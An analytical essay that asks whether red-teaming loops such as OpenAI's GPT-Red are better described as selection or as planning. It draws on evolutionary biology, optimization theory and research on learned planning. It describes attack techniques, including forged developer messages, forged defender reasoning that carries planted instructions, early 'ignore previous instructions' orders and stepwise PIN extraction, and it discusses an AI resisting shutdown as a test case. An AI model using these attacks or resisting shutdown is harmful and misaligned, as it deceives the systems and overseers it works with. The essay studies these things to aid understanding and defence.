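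A biologist who treats a cactus as an agent might describe its spines as a strategy for keeping animals away. The cactus has no strategies, but the description is a quick way to work out what the spines are for and when a cactus might do without them. Okasha thinks this works if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal.

Some flowering plants fail this condition. They grow the organs that make pollen but produce none, because genes in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, prevent it. Plants inherit those genes only through the mother, so pollen doesn't spread them. The lack of pollen can be explained by what spreads the mitochondrial genes, but not by a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that people also have conflicting aims and we still call them agents, so we could equally describe the plant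 as tolerating its mitochondria. Okasha allows that unity comes in degrees, which makes the condition less decisive but still useful.

The metaphor of natural selection itself as an agent goes back to Darwin, who wrote of it scrutinising the world daily and hourly for improvements. In a 2024 interview, Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha objects that the process is mechanical and has no foresight or goal. He also thinks the metaphor makes the simplest kind of selection look typical. Real populations seldom follow this simple pattern, in which the environment stays fixed, the best variant takes over, and average fitness rises until it can rise no further.

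The second objection is stronger, because a cactus doesn't have goals either. Veit (2021) argues in *Agential thinking* that the metaphor encourages false beliefs about how evolution proceeds, such as the belief that it always leads to better-adapted organisms. If the metaphor led to true predictions, few biologists would mind that it was literally false.

Other philosophers are more tolerant of describing natural selection as an agent. Daniel Dennett often writes of Mother Nature as a designer and regards such language as a powerful tool for reasoning. Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that Hannah Rubin has also defended treating selection as an agent, though he sides with Okasha.

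People readily see agents. Veit describes a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a large square, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions. An engineer's impression that a training loop has a goal is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Okasha's distinction fits red teaming well, with the retrained defender as the organism and the loop as the process that shaped it. Describing a defender as trying to protect a password may be useful even if nothing in the loop has a goal. But his doubts about treating selection as an agent apply to a mindless process, and a loop that includes a company's staff is not mindless. In the interview, he accepts that a committee or a firm can literally believe and decide things, provided its members can reach a decision.

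### What selection maximizes

In the simplest case, selection does maximize something. Let the trait z in Price's equation be fitness itself, and assume exact copies and fixed fitnesses. The copying term is then zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread, so the equation becomes:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all surviving variants are equally fit. In the earlier example of a variant with a 10% advantage, mean fitness rises from 1.001 towards 1.1.

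This result is closely related to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner takes Fisher's theorem to show that organisms are agents whose agenda is to maximize their fitness. According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Wilson reports that Okasha thinks no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to show it case by case.

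The algebra depends on fitness staying fixed, which supports Okasha's view, because a variant's fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Lewontin wrote in 1970 that this is common and may even be the rule.

Trees competing for light show how badly the simple result can then fail. Suppose a short tree leaves 10 seedlings when all its neighbours are short, and the number falls steadily to 5 as more of them are tall. A tall tree in the same spot always leaves one more seedling than a short tree would. Selection therefore favours tall trees at every stage until they take over, and the average falls from 10 seedlings per tree to 6.

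Selection can also cycle. For example, a population might contain three variants that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Each variant's fitness is 1, plus the share of the population that it beats, minus the share that beats it. If half of the population is rock, 30% is paper and 20% is scissors, then rock's fitness is 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, while paper's is 1.3 and scissors' is 0.8. Applying the replicator rule repeatedly gives the following shares.

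| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 12.8% | 63.2% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 8 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 1 |
| 11 | 54.2% | 0.6% | 45.2% | 1 |

Paper does well while rock is common, scissors do well once paper is common, and then rock returns. Mean fitness stays at 1 because every win for one variant is a loss for another. The swings grow in this version because the whole population changes in large steps. With smaller steps, the shares would repeat nearly the same cycle. In a real population, paper might die out when its share fell to 0.6%, and rock would then take over permanently.

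Okasha mentions that even simple models of a single gene can cycle forever under natural selection alone, without any randomness.

This matters for red teaming because when the attacker and defender both learn, each is the other's environment. Suppose a defender learns to refuse forbidden requests presented as fiction. The attacker switches to messages forged to look like they came from the developer. The defender learns to ignore those but loses some of its resistance to fiction, so the attacker goes back to fiction. Each retraining worked against the attacks used at the time, but after two rounds the developer has made little overall progress.

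The share of attacks that succeed in each round can't show whether the attacker and defender are improving or only cycling. Two chess players who only play each other may each win half their games for ten years, whether both are improving or neither is. A falling share is also ambiguous, because the attacker may have stopped improving. Distinguishing progress from cycling requires keeping part of the comparison fixed, as OpenAI did by testing late attackers against early defenders.

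Keeping old attacks in the training data also makes the defender's fitness depend on the whole history of attacks rather than only the latest, so an attacker gains less by returning to an old one. Cycling is a risk of adapting to a current opponent, and a developer can reduce that risk this way while still training against an attacker that adapts.

### Signs of selection

An observer with full records of a loop, including every variant, its score and the number of copies it left, can begin by comparing new variants with their parents on a test that played no part in producing them. If selection is working on blind variation, the new variants will be no better on average than their parents, and may well be worse. The loop improves afterwards, when it discards the bad ones. Such a loop produces a great many failures. An attacker that succeeds after ten thousand aimless attempts looks like selection,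 whereas one that regularly succeeds on its third attempt against an unfamiliar defender must be getting useful information from somewhere.

She would learn more from an experiment than from the records. She could let the loop produce and score variants as usual, but shuffle the scores before the loop uses them to select which variants to copy. High scorers would then leave no more copies than low scorers on average, so the improvement should stop if selection was causing it. If the variants keep getting better, something besides selection is improving them. If they stop getting better, the result is less conclusive, because a planner that relied on the scores for its information would also do badly once they were shuffled.

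She could also check whether the loop keeps versions that score worse but later prove to be necessary steps towards much better ones. If this happens repeatedly, luck is an unlikely explanation. She would need to know how many poor versions the loop kept that led nowhere, since it is easy to pick out the lucky ones in hindsight.

The timing of changes is another clue. Dandelions in a lawn get shorter only after a mower has cut down several generations of tall ones. Likewise, a loop that works only by selection should show no specific preparation for a new kind of attack until that kind has affected what the loop keeps. Selection can still produce protection by accident, as when thick bark that evolved against insects also helps a tree survive a fire. So if a defender resists an attack that the loop has never tried, its earlier training may have carried over. The alternative is that a person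 or a model predicted the attack, in which case an observer should be able to find the prediction and change what the loop does by changing it.

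## Recognising planning: goals, world models and looking ahead

Suppose an engineer hears that attackers will soon start hiding instructions in images. She wants next month's defender to resist at least 95% of these attacks and still finish at least 90% of its users' tasks. She considers training the defender on such images, blocking images altogether, or making the defender ask the user before acting on anything in an image. She estimates that training would give 96% resistance with 92% of tasks finished. Blocking would give 100% and 60%, and asking would give 97% and 85%, because people would tire of the questions. Only training meets both parts of her goal, so she orders a training run.

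She has planned, because she represented a goal, generated options, predicted their results, compared the predictions and acted. Without any one of these steps, it wouldn't be planning. A weather service, for example, predicts the weather but doesn't choose it. If the team built all three defenders, attacked them and released the best, that would be selection, because it would be comparing results instead of predictions. Planning doesn't require accurate estimates, so she would still have planned, though badly, if the training ruined the defender.

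When a plan has several steps, the planner uses the predicted result of each step as the starting point for predicting the next. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 plans, so planners usually examine a small share and use rough judgement to dismiss the rest.

### A loss now for a gain later

Looking several steps ahead matters most when things have to get worse before they get better. Suppose a defender scores 80 on a test that rewards both resisting attacks and finishing tasks. An old filter blocks every email containing an instruction, which stops many attacks but also hides a lot of harmless email. Change A removes the filter, and change B trains the defender to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. A alone lowers the score to 75, because more attacks succeed. B alone lowers it to 78, because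 the training slightly reduces the defender's ordinary ability and the filter hides the emails where the training would have helped. Making both changes raises the score to 95.

A process that tries one change at a time and keeps it only if the score rises will reject both A and B and stay at 80. A planner with a good enough model will predict that A and B together score 95, so it will accept A first even though the score temporarily drops to 75. A planner with a bad model might accept A and then discover that the pair scores 70.

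The simpler process could try changes two or three at a time. But 1,000 possible changes make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, far too many to try if each trial means training and testing a model.

Chance can also carry a selecting process across a dip. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) analyses simple algorithms that adjust a row of n on-off settings. One of them flips each setting with probability 1/n in each trial and never accepts a worse score, so it can cross a dip only by flipping all the necessary settings at once. If there are d of them, the probability per trial is:

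(1/n)^d × (1 − 1/n)^(n − d)

With 100 settings, the chance is about one in 27,000 when two particular settings have to change, and one in 2.7 million when three do. An algorithm modelled on natural evolution sometimes accepts a worse score, so it can cross the dip in smaller steps. It is much faster when the dip is wide, though still slow.

Natural populations cross dips in two ways. In a small population, a harmful mutation sometimes spreads to every member by luck, and later mutations then raise fitness from that lower level. In a large population, a few members nearly always carry the harmful mutation, and one of their descendants may acquire the second mutation needed to cross the dip before the line dies out. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled populations that could either take an immediately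 helpful mutation or cross a dip to something better. Intermediate-sized populations were the least likely to cross. By their formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% takes over a population of 50 about once in 85 times, but a population of 1,000 only once in 24 billion.

In Ochs and Desai's model, the outcome depends on population size, mutation rates and the strength of selection. No part of the model makes predictions, although they describe some of these populations as "farsighted". *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) proves that, if fitnesses are random and many mutations are possible, a single step down is enough to make an uphill path onwards almost certain to exist. A loop could take that step by luck, so crossing one dip is little evidence of planning.

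### Search in a model and trial in the world

The engineer compared defenders that did not exist yet, while a mower acts on dandelions that already exist. John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates the difference with a pile of rocks. The task is to find the heaviest rock that is no heavier than a reference weight. One way is to put the rocks on a balance one by one, throw away any that outweigh the reference, and keep the heaviest found so far. Another is to weigh every rock beforehand, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, run the same procedure on them, and then fetch the chosen rock. An observer who knows only the algorithm therefore can't tell whether the search happens in the world or in a model.

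The spreadsheet takes more work to make, but it can be used to answer later questions, such as which rocks add up to ten kilos, without anyone lifting a rock. The main attraction of a world model is that its owner can collect information before knowing what it will be for, and doesn't have to start again with each new problem. The balance method depends only on the balance working, while the spreadsheet adds other sources of error. The scale might drift, somebody might mistype a figure, or the person sent to fetch the chosen rock might pick up the wrong one.

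A developer faces the same choice. A model of how defenders respond to training lets her quickly reject bad changes, including changes nobody has made, but it will mislead her wherever it is wrong. Attacking a real defender is slower and shows only how that defender handles those attacks.

### Three attempts to draw the line

Nobody has found a definition of optimization that everyone accepts. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, observes that people tend to feel they know it when they see it. One difficulty is that anyone can describe whatever a system did as what it was optimizing for, so even a dropped plate would count as a perfect optimizer for ending up broken on the floor.

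*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process, so good results alone don't qualify a system. A system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though its designer was.

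A chess program that generates moves, follows them through a tree of replies and scores the positions clearly qualifies. Evolution is harder to place. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer that selects organisms for genetic fitness. They use it to explain how one optimizer can produce another, since evolution produced human brains, which themselves search for plans. But a footnote says the comparison is only an evocative analogy, which they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. Read strictly, their definition excludes evolution, because natural selection doesn't consult an explicit fitness function.

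Chess also shows how hard the definition can be to apply. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play well without a built-in search would have to learn something like one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Internal activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. A *probe*, a small program trained to read information out of a network's internal activity, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this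 varies a great deal between positions.

This is good evidence of looking ahead, but Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicit objective for judging possible outcomes. A system may also look ahead and then not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned preferences could override its look-ahead.

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in reply to this definition, which he thought was too narrow. His examples range from a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or moving parts, to a chess program. Between them are the thermostat and the guided missile, which are controllers. He thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program, so a definition that requires search will miss some systems that matter.

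A chess program fits both sides of Demski's distinction between selection and control. Its internal search is selection, but the program as a whole is a controller because it cannot take back a move in the game. Calling a red-team loop a selection process in Demski's sense therefore does not rule out foresight.

Demski counts evolution as selection, but readers of the essay objected that evolution fits his criteria badly. Natural selection can't try any option, because it can only modify existing organisms. His criteria also say that an option's quality should not depend on earlier choices, but how well an organism does depends on the organisms around it, which earlier selection shaped. And there is no final output, because every generation has to survive. In these respects, natural selection looks more like a controller. Demski grants that evolution is more like an algorithm that has to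 perform as it runs than one judged only at the end.

He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Someone who wants to know how well a chess program plays will treat it as a controller, while someone studying its tree of moves will treat it as a selection process. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask which of the two a red-team loop is, but whether any part of the loop predicts the results of options before trying them is still a question of fact.

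Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* takes the opposite approach to Hubinger and colleagues and defines optimization by what a system does. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, and it continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with:

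x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first step moves the guess from 1 to 1.004. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it to 2.916, and the program still ends up at 1.414. Like every basin, this one has an edge, and a guess of 100 is outside it. The next step overshoots to about −3,899, and later guesses get even further from 1.414.

This kind of optimization does not require an agent. A tree grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, but nobody can divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because spilled water has no tendency to go back into the bottle.

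Flint doesn't say whether chess programs or natural selection as a process are optimizing systems, but his definition implies answers. A population in which one variant is always the fittest qualifies, because under the replicator rule it ends in the same state from almost any starting mixture. The population that swung more and more widely between rock, paper and scissors does not qualify. A chess program facing a much weaker opponent is an optimizing system, because it tends towards won positions even if someone moves one of its pawns mid-game. It has no such tendency against an equal opponent, although it looks ahead just as carefully.

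A reviewer whose critique is posted with Flint's essay objects that, if optimization is what makes AI dangerous, then pandemics and runaway global warming are the same kind of danger, since bacteria and a warming climate optimize too. The reviewer thinks agency also requires learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it will be in.

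### Algorithms that model the fitness landscape

Some search methods lie between blind trial and planning. They build a model of the *fitness landscape*, which assigns a score to every possible design. People often picture this landscape as hills and valleys.

An *estimation-of-distribution algorithm* uses such a model to choose what to try next. *Gray-box optimization and factorized distribution algorithms* (2017) describes a version that generates a batch of random designs, scores them and selects the best. The algorithm then builds a statistical model of what the best designs have in common, draws a new batch from the model, and repeats the process. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes the model as what evolves, in place of the population in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

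For the email filter, the algorithm might start with 100 defenders: 25 with neither change (scoring 80), 25 with only A (75), 25 with only B (78) and 25 with both (95). If it keeps the best 25, all of them have both changes, and so will the next batch. The algorithm has crossed the dip in one round because its first batch happened to include defenders with both changes, not because it predicted that they would do well.

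*Surrogate-assisted evolutionary algorithms* do make such predictions. Engineers use them when each real test is expensive, as in shaping a car body. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* that a model that takes little compute, called the surrogate, learns from the designs tested so far and predicts how new ones will score. The algorithm generates many candidates, uses the predictions to discard most of them, and tests a few for real. It chooses some because their predicted scores are good and others because their predictions are uncertain. It then adds the results to the surrogate's data.

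If no new tests are possible, the algorithm may settle on a "false optimum", a design that looks good only because the surrogate's prediction is wrong. Natural selection among dandelions on a lawn can't make this error, because it depends on how each plant fares under the real mower, not on a prediction.

A surrogate used to discard the worse half of a batch needs to put the designs in the right order, but it doesn't need to be accurate in every other respect. Han and colleagues compared TabPFNv2, a general-purpose model for tables of data, with the Gaussian process, an older statistical method, on 29 test functions, each at three levels of complexity. The Gaussian process had slightly more significant wins on error size, 40 against 37, but TabPFNv2 was better at ordering designs, with 52 wins against 33.

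*Selection vs Control* points out that when each test takes a lot of resources, an algorithm may even plan which designs to test to learn the most about the landscape. Such an algorithm is a planner, because it represents a score, predicts results and compares them to choose what to do, but it is a very narrow one. Its world model contains only designs and scores, so it can't predict that an opponent will adapt or that someone will shut the project down.

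### Five tests for planning

Planning comes in degrees, so five separate tests are more useful than a single definition:

1. Does some part of the system represent a goal?
2. Does the system judge options in a model before trying them?
3. Will it accept a loss now for a later gain?
4. Does it adjust to a foreseen change before meeting it?
5. Does it act to protect its own future operation?

The best way to look for a represented goal is to change the part that seems to hold it and see whether the system heads for something else. Flint calls the capacity to be redirected this way *retargetability*. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different spot.

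Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues in which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that someone can predict it by assuming it optimizes a particular quantity. For example, an observer might predict a mouse's turns in a maze by assuming it wants cheese. But a mouse that had learned always to turn left would behave the same way if the cheese were always on the left, so the observer has to move the cheese to tell the two explanations apart.

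A goal can also be something other than a score. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes that intelligent agents have models of how they want the world to be. An artist may have an ideal of a painting or a cathedral and keep moving towards it, without being able to say how much worse each alternative would be. An observer who looked only for a number that the system maximizes could miss such a goal.

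It is harder to tell whether a system judges options in a model, because the options it rejects may not show in its behaviour. As Sion points out in *Before the Choice* (2026), an agent that turns left at a junction may have compared two routes, repeated a stored response or followed a simple rule. Examining its internal activity helps only partly, because a network may contain information about a possible future without having worked out that future or used the information to choose.

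Probing can also fail. In one experiment, Sion used a probe to identify which of two routes, neither chosen by the model, would continue. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model represented no such routes, since a different probe might have found them. But a more powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore aims to minimise the planning done by its own decoder.

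Editing a network's internal activity can give stronger evidence that it uses a world model than reading that activity alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they edited that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. So the network had a world model and used it, though predicting legal moves does not require a plan.

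Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning in language models. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to write something beforehand that leads up to it. In their simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant".

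They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and only the largest succeeded consistently. When they suppressed the features that represented the planned word, models became less likely to choose "an" correctly. The same models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, even when they had identified a rhyme early. An earlier study found planning across a whole line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, so current models probably plan further ahead.

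In a loop that includes people, some of the modelling happens in documents and meetings, where an observer can read the forecasts. She still has to check whether the forecasts affect what the loop does, because a team may write a careful forecast after it has made its decision.

An observer could test whether a system accepts a loss for the sake of a later gain by taking the gain away. In the email example, she would make the training unavailable and tell whoever or whatever proposes changes. A planner should then leave the filter in place, because the only reason for removing it is gone. A process that keeps some worse versions by chance, or on a fixed schedule, would remove the filter as often as before.

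A system can adjust to a change before it arrives without predicting it. Many trees drop their leaves before the hard frosts, partly in response to shortening days, because trees that did so fared better in past winters. A streetlamp can keep a tree in leaf for longer, even though the frost comes no later. A fair test therefore needs a change that neither the system nor its predecessors have encountered. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a system that searches can adapt its actions to a new situation immediately, whereas the process that trained it can only modify it afterwards. Suppose a developer announces that next month's attacks will arrive by voice for the first time, and the loop starts building defences against voice attacks this month. If it stops when the developer withdraws the announcement, it was acting on a forecast of those attacks.

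Self-protection is the most worrying behaviour on the list, but it is weak evidence of planning. Selection often produces it, as thorns and thick bark show, because organisms that survive leave more offspring. A planner has reason to protect itself only if its model includes the interruption and the interruption would get in the way of its goal. A chess program can look twenty moves ahead and do nothing to avoid being switched off, because its model contains only the board. An observer could therefore schedule one shutdown before a system's task is due and another after it has finished. A planner whose only goal is to finish the task should resist the early shutdown and ignore the late one. If the system resists both, it may have a general habit of self-protection, or goals that extend beyond the task.

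## Classifying the loop part by part

The five tests for planning give different results for different parts of GPT-Red's loop. The table below shows the results for three parts and for the whole loop, and the reasons follow.

| Test | Weight update | Attacker within one attempt | Staff who choose tests and data | Loop as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents a goal | Yes, as a thermostat does | Yes, in its instructions | Yes | Yes, if one target governs all the parts |
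| Judges options in a model first | Only the effect of tiny changes | Probably | Yes | Where staff decide |
| Accepts a loss for a later gain | No | Yes, within the attempt | Yes | Where staff decide |
| Adjusts to a foreseen change | No | Unclear | Yes | Where staff decide |
| Protects its own operation | No | Unclear | Yes, as any company does | Only through staff |
| Verdict | Directed, but not a planner | Planner with a short horizon | Planner | Breeding |

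### The weight update

Reinforcement learning is close to selection because every update uses past trials to make the kinds of response that scored well more likely.

Suppose a defender ignores a planted instruction in 60% of trials, for a reward of 1, and obeys it in the other 40%, for a reward of 0. Let a single weight, w, set the probability p of ignoring it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

When the probability p is 60%, w is 0.405. The average reward equals p, so it rises with w at a rate of p(1 − p), or 0.24. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm adds 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 to w, and the defender then ignores the instruction in 62.8% of trials.

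The slope, p(1 − p), is also the variance of the rewards. Variance also sets the speed of improvement in the simplest case of Price's equation, because a process can favour some variants over others only if they differ. If the defender always obeyed the instruction, the slope would be zero and the update could not change its behaviour.

But the update differs from natural selection in how it arrives at a change. Mutation would have moved w up or down at random, and selection would have kept the version that did better. The update instead calculated that w should go up. In a real model, it makes this calculation for billions of weights at once, and the full list of slopes is the *gradient*. If a program instead added an independent random number to each of a billion weights, typically only about one part in 30,000 of the total change would lie along the gradient, and half the time that part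 would point the wrong way.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares learning methods by how precisely they trace success to its causes. An evolutionary method uses only the final result for each model, while REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses the model's decisions. If a model plays 100 games of Pong, makes 200 decisions in each and wins 12 games, REINFORCE encourages all 2,400 decisions from the wins and discourages the other 17,600, including many good ones. These mistakes average out over enough games, and refined versions of the method need a third to a tenth as much data as evolution.

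A planning method called PILCO learns a model of its surroundings and tries out series of actions in that model. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, whereas methods like REINFORCE may struggle to do so in 10,000. However, PILCO needs too much computation to handle much harder problems.

The weight update passes the first of the five tests the way a thermostat does. Staff can change what the update brings about by changing the reward, which works like a dial. On the second test, the slope is a prediction of sorts, since it estimates the effect of changing a weight, though only for tiny changes. But the algorithm takes each step by formula, like Demski's guided missile, and doesn't compare several possible updates before choosing one.

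The weight update fails the other three tests. In the email example, removing the filter lowered the score by five points before retraining produced a net gain, so an update that followed the slope would leave the filter in place. A noisy batch of trials may move the weights to a worse setting, but it would do so just as often if no better setting lay beyond. Neither announcing next month's voice attacks nor planning to end the training run early would affect the update.

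Training can produce a model that looks ahead. When an attacker uses nineteen drafts to learn about a defender and succeeds with the twentieth, the reward can strengthen the behavior that produced all twenty.

### When mutation and gradient descent agree

Gradient descent lowers a *loss*, a measure of error, by repeatedly moving each weight a little way down its slope. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple kind of random mutation does the same thing on average. Their process starts with a single network and repeats three steps:

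1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.
2. Measure the change in the loss.
3. Keep the new weights if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by ΔU, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The larger β is, the less often the process accepts a worse network. Mutations go uphill as often as downhill, but the process rejects some of the uphill ones, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steep. This leaves a drift downhill. For very small mutations, the average change in each weight per trial is:

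−(βσ² / 2) × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the process never accepts a worse network, the average change still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The drift can be hard to see in the noise. With σ = 0.1, β = 1 and a slope of 1, each trial moves a weight by 0.005 on average, while a typical mutation is twenty times larger. After n trials, the drift adds up to 0.005n and the random wandering to about 0.1√n, so the drift matches the wandering only after about 400 trials.

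The correspondence is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, although Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations that it can also hold for finite mutations, in both shallow and deep networks. It applies to the average over many independent runs, and any single run also contains noise. It also requires the process to accept or reject each mutation according to the change in loss. More elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those that use populations of communicating networks or mutate a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

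Whitelam and colleagues stress that their process needs no population. This makes the result mathematically stronger but less comparable to biology, because a single network competing only with its latest mutant is a minimal case of selection.

The theorem shows how little foresight gradient descent needs, because enough small blind trials would have found the same direction. It does not show that gradient descent is evolution. An observer who saw only the average path of the weights could not tell which process had produced it without also seeing the rejected mutations or a record of the calculation.

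### Pope's case against the comparison

The comparison between evolution and training matters most in an argument about sudden danger. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for reproductive success, but people then developed science and contraception very quickly by evolutionary standards. Nate Soares and others worry that a trained AI will make a similar leap in ability and lose the good behaviour it learned in training. They call this a *sharp left turn*.

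In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. At two updates a second for twenty years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution updates the genes once. In most species, death erases everything the brain has learned, but human culture lets people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of this learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training has no such bottleneck, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

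Pope makes a related argument about values. People today behave differently from their ancestors, but each modern brain learns from scratch in modern surroundings, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one. This difference in behaviour therefore doesn't show how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

GPT-Red's long attempts restore a little of the two-level structure. The attacker learns from the defender's responses during an attempt, and its working notes disappear at the end, somewhat as a brain's learning does at death. But an attempt has far fewer than a billion steps, and the weight update uses the record of the attempt as well as the reward, whereas genes do not store what an animal learned.

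Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks the worry doesn't depend on it. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, checked that they did well in Africa, and left. If she came back today, she would be surprised to find ice cream, video games and birth control, even though she had foresight and tested her design. Byrnes grants that developers can supervise their models more closely than Ev did, but doubts this will be enough once AIs can keep making discoveries for themselves.

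Pope's argument works well against using the sudden leap in human history to predict one in AI training. It doesn't change how the weight update is classified, which depends on how the algorithm works, not on human history. Byrnes's story shows that putting a planner in charge does not remove the risk of unintended results.

Pope sees risk in the wider loop. He thinks progress could still speed up sharply if AIs did AI research or refined their own training data. He considers the data route riskier because it could create strange feedback loops that lead a model away from human-compatible values, though he expects the risk to be manageable. OpenAI's slow loop partly resembles the data route, since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and wrote attacks used to train GPT-5.6.

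### The attacker within one attempt

The attacker's weights are fixed during an attempt, so it can improve only through what it reads and writes. It reads the defender's responses to its drafts and feedback from judge models, and it can write code that generates variants of an attack.

Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker that extracted a secret four-digit PIN by asking a series of questions that each narrowed the range of possibilities. If every answer is yes or no, 14 questions are enough to find one number among 10,000, whereas guessing takes about 5,000 tries on average. No single question had to reveal the PIN, so the attacker took steps that succeeded only in combination. This is good evidence of directed variation and some evidence of looking ahead, though the attacker could have learned the routine in training and repeated it without predicting anything.

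The same caution applies to one of GPT-Red's most effective attacks. GPT-Red forges text in the style of the defender's own reasoning, and the defender mistakes the planted instructions for part of it. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. The forged reasoning appeared only later, as the defenders became harder to fool. The attacker may therefore be reusing a method that training favoured over many attempts, rather than working it out on the spot.

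The evidence that the attacker represents a goal is stronger. The attacker receives its goal in its instructions, and if that goal changes from leaking a password to deleting a folder, its attacks change to match, even when the new goal was not used in its training.

There is good evidence that GPT-Red also tests options in a model. It practised for the vending machine attack in a simulation, which it used to choose an attack for the real agent. That simulation was a world model, even though it was outside GPT-Red's weights. In ordinary attempts, GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender itself, so it has less need to predict the results.

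In another exercise, the attacker had ten data-theft tasks and could choose which to work on next, carrying lessons from one to another. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, using the same tools, made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. The set-up allowed planning across more than one attack, but the result doesn't prove that GPT-Red planned, since it may simply have been better at each task.

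The attacker is best classified as a planner whose plans usually extend no further than the current attempt. An experimenter could test this by telling the attacker, halfway through, that its final attack will go to a different defender, and describing that defender. A planner should change its choice of attack before it sees the new defender respond. If the attacker keeps refining whatever worked on the old defender, it is probably only reacting to feedback.

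Self-protection is harder to judge. The attacker's reward depends on the attempt, so it gains nothing directly by surviving after the attempt ends. But the attacker started as a general-purpose model and could have kept other habits from that stage.

### The people or agents who choose the tests

OpenAI's staff clearly plan. They kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks for testing instead of training, giving up some possible robustness to get a measurement they could trust later.

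Wallace and colleagues also prepare for changes that have not happened yet. They built many attack scenarios by converting the tasks on which OpenAI trains its ordinary models, so they can extend the attacker's practice as those models take on new kinds of work.

However, not every sensible choice by staff is evidence of foresight. In the jailbreak scenarios, a filter rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation. The filter shows foresight if staff anticipated this trick, but it is a repair if they added the filter after an attacker had collected rewards that way.

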